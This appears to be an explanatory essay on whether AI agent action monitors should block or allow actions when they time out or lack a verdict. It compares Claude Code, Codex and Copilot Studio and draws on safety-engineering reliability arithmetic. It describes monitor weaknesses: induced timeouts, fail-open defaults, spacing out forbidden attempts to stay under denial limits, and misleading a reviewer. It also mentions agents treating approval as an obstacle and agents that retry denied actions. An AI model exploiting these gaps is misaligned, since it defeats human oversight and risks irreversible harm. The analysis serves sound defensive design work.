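# When agent monitors should fail closed, and what failing closed costs

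## What does it mean for an agent monitor to fail closed?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add an action monitor, which is a program or a second AI model that checks each proposed action before it runs and can stop it. The monitor's verdict on an action is normally allow or block. If the monitor crashes, runs out of time or lacks a fact it needs for a verdict, a rule written in advance determines what happens to the action. The monitor fails closed if that rule stops the action, and fails open if the rule lets it run.

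Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud storage bill. The agent finds a folder named "old-exports", which nobody has opened for a year, and proposes to delete it. The monitor does not reply within its ten-second limit.

If the monitor fails open, the agent deletes the folder. That lowers the bill as intended if the folder held only duplicates, but it may have held the only copy of the company's invoices. If the monitor fails closed, the folder stays where it is, along with any invoices in it. If it holds only duplicates, the company keeps paying for them, and that part of the job waits until a person approves the deletion. Nobody can tell from the timeout alone which kind of folder it is. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* describes a broadly similar incident, a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, after one of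 the company's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment, though Amazon blamed human error.

A monitor can make two errors. It can stop a harmless, wanted action, which is a false block (or false positive), or let a harmful action through, which is a miss (or false negative). A better monitor makes both errors rarer, whereas the failure rule determines which one an uncertain verdict can cause. Failing closed can cause a false block but never a miss, while failing open can cause only a miss.

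*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate monitor instead of having the agent check itself. Training has optimised the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The monitor only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

The monitor also has to check an action before it runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes a denial before the action, which prevents it, from a denial afterwards, which only withholds the result from the agent. Denying a deletion afterwards is useless because the folder is already gone. The paper defines failing closed as denying the action when the enforcement machinery breaks, for example when the system cannot reach its policy store. But a monitor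 that is working properly can also fail to return a clear answer, and the system must then either stop the action or run it.

### Three kinds of uncertain verdict

**No verdict** means that the monitor timed out, crashed, or returned output that the surrounding software could not read. The silence over "old-exports" is an example, and it is ordinarily evidence about the monitor's machinery more than about the folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the monitor in the company's coding agent Codex, states that the software reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

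How much a timeout reveals depends on whether harmful actions cause more of them. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | timeout) = P(timeout | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(timeout).

Suppose one proposed deletion in 100 is harmful. If harmful and harmless deletions time out equally often, the chance that a timed-out deletion is harmful is still one in 100. If harmful ones time out five times as often, perhaps because long and convoluted commands take longer to check, the chance rises to about one in 21. An attacker who learns that a monitor fails open also has a reason to cause timeouts on purpose, so timeouts can no longer be assumed to be accidental.

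A monitor can run properly and still return an explicit "unknown" because it lacks a fact. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes an example. The monitor there does not receive the output of earlier commands. If the agent proposes a forced deletion whose target is a variable standing for a path, and the path appeared only in that output, the monitor cannot tell what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The block clears once the user names the exact path or the agent writes the path out in full.

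*The Agent Knew* (2026) gives a short proof that a cleverer monitor would not help with a gap like this. The proof compares two worlds with the same task, tools and random seed, which differ only in whether a backup of the folder exists. Until the agent comes across that fact, everything it reads is identical in both worlds, so its actions are identical too, as is everything a monitor of the agent could read, including the activations inside the model. Any such monitor must therefore flag the deletion equally often in both worlds. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, is exactly 0.5, the same as a coin toss. With the deciding fact in view, a monitor of the Gemma-4 model in that work reached 0.96. The monitor therefore needs a second channel that fetches the fact before the action runs.

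Not every missing or unreadable input should count as "unknown". *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns automatic checks on an agent's work, allows three verdicts: PASS, REJECT and INCAPACITY. The checker may return INCAPACITY only if the call to it was malformed or a reference file it depends on is absent or unreadable. An empty or garbled file from the agent does not qualify, on the ground that "nothing to check" is already an answer. This distinction seems right for monitors too. If a monitor treated an agent's garbled output as unknown and let unknown actions run, the agent could get an action past the monitor by describing it badly.

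**A score near the threshold.** Many monitors score an action before deciding whether to block it. Suppose scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the monitor blocks at 0.5 or above, and the deletion scores 0.48. The monitor allows it, though a slightly different wording of the command might have pushed the score over the threshold. A designer who distrusts such close calls can treat scores from 0.4 up to 0.6 as uncertain and apply the failure rule to them. Failing closed on those scores is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.4, and failing open is equivalent to raising it to 0.6. As with any change of threshold, catching more harmful actions means blocking more harmless ones. Changing the threshold doesn't affect timeouts, because they produce no score.

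Because of these differences, one rule may not suit every uncertain verdict. Retrying may fix a timeout, but it won't resolve an unknown verdict because the same fact will still be missing. When a score is close, the monitor may already have all the available facts and still be in doubt, so the decision depends on how bad each error would be. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, build a similar distinction into a controller for business processes such as insurance claims. When required facts are missing, the controller lists them and holds the action. When it cannot determine which version of a policy applies, it pauses. When doubt remains about an assessment, it lets a reversible action run under observation and sends an irreversible one to a reviewer. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is slight. The researchers tested it in a scripted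 replay of 42 cases, under policies they stipulated themselves, and mainly checked whether the controller catches out-of-date approvals.

The log should keep uncertain verdicts separate from real ones, whatever the rule does with the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on a third entry, "unevaluated", for cases where the system reached no verdict. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 comply with the rules, 50 break them and 50 go unevaluated. The compliance rate is 95% if the unevaluated actions count as compliant, 90% if they count as violations, and 94.7% (900 of 950) if they are left out. If a monitor fails closed and records every timeout as a violation, the agent will look worse than it is, and readers won't be able to tell why from the final figure.

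### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for refusing when in doubt is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, which they traced to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle denies access unless a listed condition permits it, instead of granting access by default and listing the exceptions.

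They gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and denying access to those objects is safer. Second, people tend to notice when access is wrongly refused sooner than when it is wrongly granted. Suppose an office lists the people who may open the payroll file, and a clerk leaves out Maria, who needs it. She can't do her work, complains, and is on the list by lunchtime. If the office instead lists the people who may not open the file, and the clerk forgets to add someone who has just changed departments, that person can read the payroll for years without anyone having cause to complain.

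The argument also applies to agent monitors, but less strongly. It works best when somebody is waiting for the result. If a monitor wrongly blocks an agent that is working overnight, the error can go unnoticed until morning. Saltzer and Schroeder also had in mind design and programming mistakes, which someone corrects after a complaint. When the monitor is an AI model that misjudges one in fifty harmless deletions, a complaint may get that one deletion allowed without lowering the error rate.

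Strictly, the 1975 principle covers only access that nobody has permitted. The Linux Documentation Project's *Fail Safe*, a chapter of advice for programmers, extends it to a checker that breaks. It says that a security-critical program that receives malformed input, or reaches a state its author thought impossible, should deny service and stop processing the request. This is the modern sense of failing closed. An intruder can exploit a monitor that fails closed by keeping it too busy to answer, which stops authorised people from using the system. Saltzer and Schroeder counted that as a security violation.

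### Why "fail-safe" is ambiguous

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot come in through and people inside may use only in an emergency. Some electric locks need power to stay locked, so a power cut would unlock the door, letting people escape a fire but also letting thieves in. Others need power to unlock, so the door would stay shut and the stock would be secure.

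Lock makers call a lock that opens when it fails "fail-safe" and one that stays shut "fail-secure". In computer security, a fail-safe default refuses access. "Fail-safe" has opposite meanings in the two fields because lock makers are concerned with harm to people, and security engineers with harm to property or secrets. "Fail closed" and "fail open" avoid this ambiguity because they describe what happens to the action without implying that the result is safe.

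Access to computer systems has the same ambiguity as doors. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci lays out the reasoning behind Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle. Denied access is a safe state, meaning one can leave the system without causing harm. A user whose request fails falls back to denied access, so the failure is safe. Massacci argues that this holds only if people want the system in order to use information, an assumption Saltzer and Schroeder never stated. Someone who fails to get a file is no worse off than before asking, but someone who fails to get control of a machine may be much worse off, because the machine carries on with whatever it was doing.

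In one of Massacci's examples, attackers flooded the internet connection of a building's heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating went off altogether. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. If the software had also refused manual access, things might have been worse. Massacci describes the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 in similar terms. The pilots tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings, and the override failed. Calling this a denied permission is a metaphor, but the example shows that refusing control can itself be dangerous.

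Some actions that agents propose would change something stable, while others would end an existing danger. Deleting "old-exports" is the first sort, so refusing it leaves the company where it was. The same agent might later find the password to the company's storage on a public website and propose revoking it. If the monitor times out again and fails closed, the password stays valid and anyone who finds it can use it.

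## What do current agent monitors do when they have no clear verdict?

If the monitor times out on an agent's request to revoke a password, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would leave the password valid. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making company agents, lets an action run by default when an outside monitor times out, so an agent built with it would revoke the password.

### Claude Code's auto mode

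In auto mode, Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each step, and a second AI model reviews its actions instead. As of late November 2026, interactive sessions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator chooses another.

Many actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, forbidding or asking about particular actions. It then approves almost all read-only actions, along with edits to files in the project folder other than sensitive ones such as its own settings. Most of the remaining actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, go to the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the edits are exempt because programmers can review them later through version control and because checking them would delay routine coding.

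An action that skips review runs whether or not the monitor is working, so no failure rule applies to it. A user's rule allowing a narrow command may also exempt a destructive version that the user didn't foresee, in which someone has added an argument. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* acknowledges this gap. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that allows every shell command. An optional setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, so every shell command has to wait for the monitor.

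The monitor sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes the output of earlier commands so that hostile text in a web page cannot reach the monitor. Without that output, the monitor lacks some facts, such as the path in the forced deletion described earlier. Claude Code fills one of these gaps by running a status check before any command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, and showing the monitor whether any such changes exist. This check is a second channel of the kind required by the two-worlds proof, though it supplies only one type of fact.

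If a fact stays missing, written guidance determines what the monitor does. The guidance favours blocking a forced deletion whose target is unknown. But if the monitor cannot tell whether a code repository is public, Anthropic has it judge an upload by the content and the other rules, and not block for that reason alone. This difference seems reasonable because the deletion could destroy anything, whereas the content of an upload is often enough to tell whether it would be harmful in public.

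Anthropic designed the monitor to run in two stages. The first stage tells the model to "err on the side of blocking" and has it read the input and answer yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the second stage gives the model the same input and asks it to reason carefully before deciding.

When the first stage is in doubt, it sends the action to a second stage, and only the second stage can block. On Anthropic's own traffic, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but the monitor also missed more actions that it should have blocked. The second stage can add misses but can't correct the first stage's, because it reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. These details may have changed, since Anthropic says that by September 2026 the monitor in most sessions scored each action on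 an internal severity scale.

### When auto mode gets no verdict

In many sessions, Anthropic's server checks actions within the same requests that produce the agent's output. In the rest, Claude Code sends separate requests to a monitor model, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

Claude Code denies an action if the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on that action, perhaps because its check timed out or the reply broke off. If the server does not review the session at all, for example because a company's network gateway strips out the request for review, Claude Code sends its own monitor requests instead. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session opens in Manual mode, in which the user approves most edits, commands and network requests. Auto mode can be unavailable because an administrator has disabled it, the chosen model does not support it, or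 Anthropic has switched it off.

The fallback requests can fail too, and Anthropic prescribes different responses for different causes:

- If the monitor model is overloaded or unreachable, the action does not run, and the agent usually tries again a few seconds later.
- If the monitor's answer is unreadable, the action does not run either, and a retry usually works.
- If a separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request because of something earlier in the conversation, Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe. It also tells the agent to move on to other tasks, since the same conversation would set off the filter again.
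- If the conversation is too long for the monitor to read, an interactive session asks the user to decide. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, and the action does not run.

All of these fail closed when nobody is there, but they differ in whether the agent should retry. Retrying against the filter wastes time because it will never succeed, but after a momentary overload, an agent that gives up abandons work that would have gone ahead seconds later. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies use AI models, an "unavailable" message sometimes means that the customer's account has no permission to use the monitor model, and every retry then fails until someone grants it.

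A verdict can also apply to the wrong action. Companies can attach scripts to Claude Code that rewrite a command before it runs. If a script changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the server approved the earlier version.

Auto mode fails open in one place. An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. The monitor reviews the assignment, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally its work and the report it sends back. If the monitor is unavailable for that last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is less alarming than letting an unchecked command run, because the subagent's actions have already been through the usual checks and the report changes nothing until the main agent acts on it.

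### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can write only inside its workspace and cannot reach the network. It asks for approval when it needs to go further, for instance to download a package or edit a file elsewhere. The request normally goes to the user, but it goes to a separate reviewer agent if Auto-review is on.

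In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review, and 720 went to the reviewer. Codex exempts actions that the sandbox confines, whereas Claude Code exempts many actions because their types are considered harmless. If the reviewer fails, the sandbox still confines the agent, but actions inside it can do damage. For example, an agent could delete a morning's unsaved work from its own workspace without any review. The stored version history would survive because Codex makes that folder read-only.

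Auto-review's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's monitor. According to OpenAI, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. Given the same forced deletion, this reviewer could probably find the path and reach a verdict. But it also reads text that an attacker may have planted and explanations that the agent wrote. OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but Trębacz and colleagues do not trace those failures to a particular part of its input.

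The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if policy permits them. It can allow a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it. The policy denies critical-risk actions.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in a version from May 2026, states that Codex fails closed if it cannot assemble the reviewer's prompt, if the review session breaks down, or if it cannot parse the reviewer's answer. A timeout also stops the action, but Codex labels it "Timed out" instead of "Denied".

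The label determines what the agent is told next. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or else stop and ask the user. That would be poor advice after a timeout, when the original action may have been fine, so Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove danger. Claude Code makes a similar distinction on screen. It describes a missing verdict as a check that "had no usable answer", and it leaves unreadable answers and refused requests off the list of blocked actions.

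OpenAI applies the same arrangement to its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes administrator settings that require Codex to stay in the sandbox and that employees cannot override. OpenAI's engineers also let some common commands, such as listing proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without review. Codex therefore has its own list of trusted exemptions, and the point about Claude Code's list applies here too.

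### Limits on repeated denials

A denied agent can try again, and the monitor may miss a harmful action on a later attempt. If a monitor misses one harmful action in ten and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three attempts and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a monitor that has blocked one version of a command will often block the next. Still, a limit on denials keeps an agent from trying indefinitely.

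In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Codex interrupts the agent's work on the user's latest request after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

Auto mode's limit of 20 denials in total and Codex's limit of 10 in 50 reviews have different effects in long sessions. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful and the monitor wrongly blocks one reviewed action in a hundred. Auto mode will reach its limit after about 2,000 reviews, while Codex will almost never reach 10 denials in 50. Now suppose an agent makes one forbidden attempt in every six reviewed actions, and the reviewer denies each one. No stretch of 50 reviews contains more than nine denials, so Codex never interrupts the agent, while Auto mode interrupts it at the twentieth attempt. A limit on total denials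 is therefore better at catching an agent that spaces out its forbidden attempts, but a limit on the denial rate is less likely to interrupt a long, harmless session. A monitor could use both limits with little overhead.

Missing verdicts fall under different rules. Claude Code stopped counting the safety filter's refusals towards the limits on blocks in version 2.1.225. It counts missing server verdicts separately and, with some exceptions, stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it kept denying actions without stopping the turn.

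When nobody is present, Codex still interrupts the turn, and the job waits until someone comes back. Anthropic originally described a similar design, in which an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was no user to consult. Now the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working, with no limit on how often the monitor can block it.

The reversal helps with overnight jobs, where a few false blocks would otherwise waste the whole night. It also removes a safeguard that Anthropic had described as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent, and does so in the runs that nobody is watching. The monitor still checks each attempt, but judging by the arithmetic above, that is weaker protection when the number of attempts is unlimited. However, ten missing server verdicts in a row still end an unattended run. The two rules make sense together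 if the aim is to keep useful work going, because an agent whose actions the monitor blocks may find another way to finish, while one that gets no verdicts can do little beyond reading and editing.

Claude Code also denies an action when a user doesn't answer, as it does when the monitor gives no verdict. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, auto mode in a terminal asks the user directly. If the user does not respond within two minutes, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and denies such deletions immediately. In unattended runs in manual mode, Claude Code also denies any action that needs approval, unless someone has arranged for its approval in advance.

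### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Microsoft documents the opposite default. Copilot Studio has built-in defences against planted instructions, and a company can add an outside monitor ("external threat detection"). Before using any tool, such as one that sends email, the agent sends the monitor the recent conversation, earlier tool outputs, its reason for choosing the tool and the details of the proposed action. The monitor replies with allow or block.

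Microsoft gives a developer's monitor one second to decide whether an agent may use a tool. If the monitor misses the deadline, Microsoft tells developers, the agent "behaves as if your response is 'allow'" and uses the tool. Administrators can change what happens when the monitor is late or returns an error. The default setting is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". The feature was still a preview in February 2026, so the default may change.

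In Microsoft's sample request for developers, a user asks the agent to email a customer called John Doe, and the agent prepares a message with hacker@evil.com in the blind-copy field. In the sample reply, the monitor detects this and blocks the email. If the monitor took 1.1 seconds to detect it, the email would already have been sent, and nobody could recall it.

There is still a case for Copilot Studio's default of failing open, because a false block there ends the user's request. When a monitor blocks an action, the agent stops processing and tells the user that their message was blocked. In Claude Code, by contrast, the agent often only has to retry once after a false block. Suppose a Copilot Studio monitor is late on 1% of calls and an ordinary request involves 20 of them. If the system fails closed, lateness alone will end about 18% of requests (1 − 0.99²⁰). If it fails open, the same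 18% will each include at least one action that the outside monitor did not check in time, with only the built-in defences left to catch a problem.

The second outcome is clearly preferable for an agent that looks up opening hours, but it is hard to defend for one that sends email or changes customer records. An administrator of the latter would do better to switch to "Block the query". Being able to stop one action while the agent carried on would help more, because it would make failing closed much less disruptive. The one-second deadline also leaves little time for a slow second stage like auto mode's. The reply format has no "unknown" option either. Its only required field states whether to block the action, so a monitor must choose between blocking and allowing even when it has no clear verdict.

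### Documented failure rules compared

| Situation | Claude Code auto mode (November 2026) | Codex Auto-review (May 2026) | Copilot Studio with an outside monitor (February–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor times out | Action does not run; the agent may retry | Action does not run; Codex reports a timeout, not a denial | Action runs by default; an administrator can choose to block |
| Monitor fails in another way | Unreadable answer: action does not run | Unreadable answer or failed review session: action does not run | Error reply: action runs by default; an administrator can choose to block |
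| Monitor does not cover the session | Claude Code sends its own monitor requests if the server does not review; the session starts in Manual mode if auto mode is unavailable | User answers approval requests | Action runs without the outside check |
| Repeated blocks, user present | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, the turn stops | The first block stops the agent |
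| Repeated blocks, nobody present | Blocked actions do not run; the agent keeps working | The turn stops at the same limits | The first block stops the agent |

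## What has safety engineering learned about false shutdowns?

Claude Code and Codex stop an action when their monitors return no verdict. Similarly, automatic protection systems on oil platforms and in chemical plants stop the process if part of the protection system fails. Engineers in those industries calculate how often this will stop a plant that was running normally, and how much safety they would lose by making such stops rarer. Much of their arithmetic applies to agent monitors.

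### How a safety instrumented system works

A safety instrumented system is equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when the ordinary controls can't keep it safe. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, and a controller called the logic solver compares the reading with a limit. If the pressure is over the limit, the logic solver cuts the signal to a valve, which closes and stops the flow. Engineers call each such protective task a safety instrumented function, and one system usually performs many. An agent monitor has similar parts. It receives text describing an action, a model or program evaluates the action, and other software then runs or blocks it.

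Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Safety Instrumented Systems* how engineers build parts so that a fault leads to a shutdown. A shutdown valve can have a spring that closes it unless power holds it open, so a power cut stops the flow. If the valve needed power to close, a power cut would leave the plant running without protection, perhaps unnoticed until the pressure rose. Similarly, a pressure sensor that detects a fault in itself can send a reading outside the range that real pressures produce.

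Shutting down is not safe for every process. Lundteigen defines the safe state as one in which the risk of harm is gone or sufficiently reduced, and which state qualifies depends on the equipment. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running. Some chemical plants must continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping partway could let it run out of control. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Cutting the power isn't always safe either. In an example from a Norwegian University of Science and Technology exercise solution, a red traffic signal needs electricity to stay red. Where no single state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that is safe in the most critical operating mode.

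Agents also do work that is dangerous to interrupt. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database. It copies the records, switches off the old database and then connects the website to the new one. If the monitor times out and fails closed on the first step, nothing has changed, but if it does so on the last step, the website has no database.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, IEC 61511, also covers protection that engineers know to be broken. Where a safety function depends entirely on one faulty part, IEC (2003) lets the operator either bring the plant to a safe state or keep it running during the repair, but only with additional measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the working system did. If the repair takes longer than the safety calculations assumed, the operator must bring the plant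 to a safe state anyway. Copilot Studio's default would not meet this standard, because it adds no safeguard when the outside monitor times out.

### Spurious trips and failures on demand

A spurious trip is a shutdown by a safety function when no danger is present. The spurious trip rate is the expected number of these per hour. The opposite error is failing to act when danger arises. Engineers call the occurrence of danger a demand, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the function isn't working when one occurs. For an agent monitor, a spurious trip corresponds to a false block, and a failure on demand corresponds to a miss.

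Some spurious trips come from broken equipment. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* describes a valve that closes because its compressed-air connection has snapped. Others come from working equipment that responds to the wrong thing. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* mentions one fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight and another that reacts to a welder's flame. A monitor that fails closed after a crash is like the valve, and repairing the machinery would fix it. Repair would not help a monitor that misclassifies a harmless deletion as harmful, which is like the fire detectors.

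IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function, alongside its safe state and required reliability, but lets them choose the number. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that safety engineers often ignore this requirement, partly because the standards provide no formula for the rate. Inconsistent terminology may also contribute. Lundteigen and Rausand note that IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure", whereas OREDA, a collection of reliability data, classes it as critical because it stops production.

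A developer could set a similar ceiling for an agent monitor, but would have to choose the unit carefully. Auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% is a rate per action. If an agent sends 100 harmless actions an hour for review, it will face about one false block every two and a half hours. A single industrial sensor might cause a false shutdown once in 25 years, though a false block is far less disruptive than a plant shutdown. Users can't tell from a percentage alone how often work will stop, but they could from a limit on false blocks per working day.

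### Why a false shutdown costs more than lost production

A false shutdown can cost a company a lot in lost production. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* offers an example scale for rating false shutdowns, with a top band of €20 million to €50 million for a single shutdown. Ye also gives two safety reasons to keep them rare. Operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, and people have to investigate and restart the process after every false shutdown, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

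Restarting a plant is itself dangerous. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of all incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The first estimate rests on loss data from 1992 or earlier, and neither figure isolates restarts after a false trip. But those restarts share the hazards mentioned in *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), which include manual valves left in the wrong position, vague instructions, and staff who seldom perform the procedure. Staff may also be tired after long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to get the plant running again.

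In August 2008, workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia restarted a pesticide unit after a long outage for an upgrade. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand, and that the operators had too little training on the new control system. A reaction ran out of control and a vessel exploded, killing two people. That outage was planned, whereas a false shutdown gives staff no time to prepare for the restart.

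A process can also become dangerous while it is stopped. In 2002 a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi exploded five weeks after its shutdown, injuring three workers. The staff had left 1,200 gallons of a chemical inside and believed the column was isolated, but steam leaking through closed valves kept heating the chemical until it decomposed.

Restarting an agent is usually much easier, since it often only has to propose the action again. But its information may be out of date by then. Suppose a monitor holds the deletion of "old-exports" on Friday evening and a person approves it on Monday. If a colleague saved new invoices there over the weekend, the approval now covers files that nobody reviewed. Bhadane and colleagues' controller addresses this problem by checking for out-of-date approvals. An agent that halts halfway through a job is comparable to the stopped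 column, because it may leave a temporary password active or a test server open to the internet.

A trip can also be safe for one function and dangerous for another. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve on the outlet of a separator, the vessel that separates oil, gas and water on an oil platform. If the valve closes for no reason, the vessel may keep filling. An airbag that inflates without a crash can make the driver lose control. Shutdowns that are safe individually can be dangerous together, for instance if several units release gas to the same flare at once. IEC 61511 requires designers to identify such combinations in advance.

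Something similar happens if an agent copies customer records to a shared folder for a calculation and then proposes to delete the copy. A monitor designed to prevent data loss may block the deletion if it follows the rule "block when unsure", but this leaves private records where more people can read them.

Waiting can prevent some false shutdowns. Gould (2025) describes time-delayed trips, which give a plant's ordinary controls a chance to bring a reading back to normal before the safety function acts. Engineers must first calculate how long the process takes to go from the trip limit to failure, and the delay must be shorter than that. Waiting is easier for an agent monitor, because a deletion that has not run does no damage while the monitor retries its check. The exception is an action that would end an existing danger, such as revoking a leaked password.

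### One, two or three sensors

Engineers can reduce false shutdowns, or failures to shut down when needed, by installing several sensors and choosing how many must signal a problem before the plant shuts down. They call this voting. In a one-out-of-two design, either sensor can shut the plant down. In a two-out-of-two design, both must signal a problem.

Simplified formulas show the tradeoffs of each design. Let λ be the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it from tripping, and let T be the time between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that the sensor has such a fault is about λt when λt is small. A single sensor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average of λt from 0 to T, which is λT/2.

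A one-out-of-two design fails to shut down only if both sensors have hidden faults. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3. In a two-out-of-two design, a hidden fault in either sensor prevents a shutdown. The chance is about 2λt, which averages λT. A two-out-of-three design fails to shut down if both sensors in any of the three pairs have hidden faults. The chance is 3(λt)², which averages (λT)².

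To calculate the spurious trip rate, let s be the rate at which one sensor trips falsely and R the time a repair takes. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can stop the plant on its own, so the rate is 2s. With two-out-of-two voting, the first false trip occurs at a rate of 2s, but the plant stops only if the other sensor also trips falsely before the repair is finished. The probability of that is about sR, so the spurious trip rate is about 2s²R. With two-out-of-three voting, the first false trip occurs at a rate of 3s, and either of the other two sensors can then stop the plant. The probability that one does so before the repair is finished is about 2sR, so the spurious trip rate is about 6s²R.

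| Design | PFD | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λT/2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 2s²R |
| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 6s²R |

The PFD formulas appear in Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026), and the trip-rate formulas are Ye's. As used here, both assume that the sensors fail independently.

Suppose each sensor develops a hidden fault about once in 15 years and trips falsely about once in 25. Engineers test the sensors every year, and a repair takes 72 hours. Then λT is 0.066 and s is 0.0000045 per hour. With these inputs the formulas reproduce Kenexis' published comparison of the four designs, apart from rounding:

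- **One-out-of-one:** the sensor fails 3.3% of the time when the plant needs it, and causes a false shutdown once in 25 years.
- **One-out-of-two:** failures on demand drop to 0.15%, but false shutdowns double to one in 13 years.
- **Two-out-of-two:** failures on demand double to 6.6%, and false shutdowns almost disappear, at one in 39,000 years.
- **Two-out-of-three:** failures on demand are 0.44% and false shutdowns come once in 13,000 years.

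With two sensors, engineers can reduce either false shutdowns or failures to shut down when needed, but only by increasing the other. A third sensor lets them reduce both. It also costs more and complicates the design, and Kenexis recommends a single sensor wherever one meets the targets for both errors.

### Common-cause failure

A false shutdown once in 39,000 years is not believable. The calculation treats the two sensors as independent, but a technician who calibrates one wrongly will probably make the same mistake on the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Lundteigen's examples include two valves that both fail to close because water has got into their actuators and frozen. The root cause is poor design, and it affects both valves because the plant bought them to the same specification. Engineers call such a link between devices a coupling factor. Lundteigen's list of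 coupling factors includes using the same model or version of a device, similar software logic, and maintenance by the same people.

The usual correction assumes that a fraction β of each device's failures hits all the devices at once. Typical values for hidden faults are 1% to 10%. The correction adds βλT/2 to the PFD of the one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three designs, and βs to the spurious trip rate of the two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three designs. It also multiplies λ and s in their original formulas by 1 − β. Suppose β is 5% for both kinds of failure:

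| Design | PFD, independent | PFD, β = 5% | False shutdown, independent | False shutdown, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 0.15% | 0.30% | once in 13 years | once in 13 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | 6.6% | once in 39,000 years | once in 500 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.44% | 0.56% | once in 13,000 years | once in 490 years |

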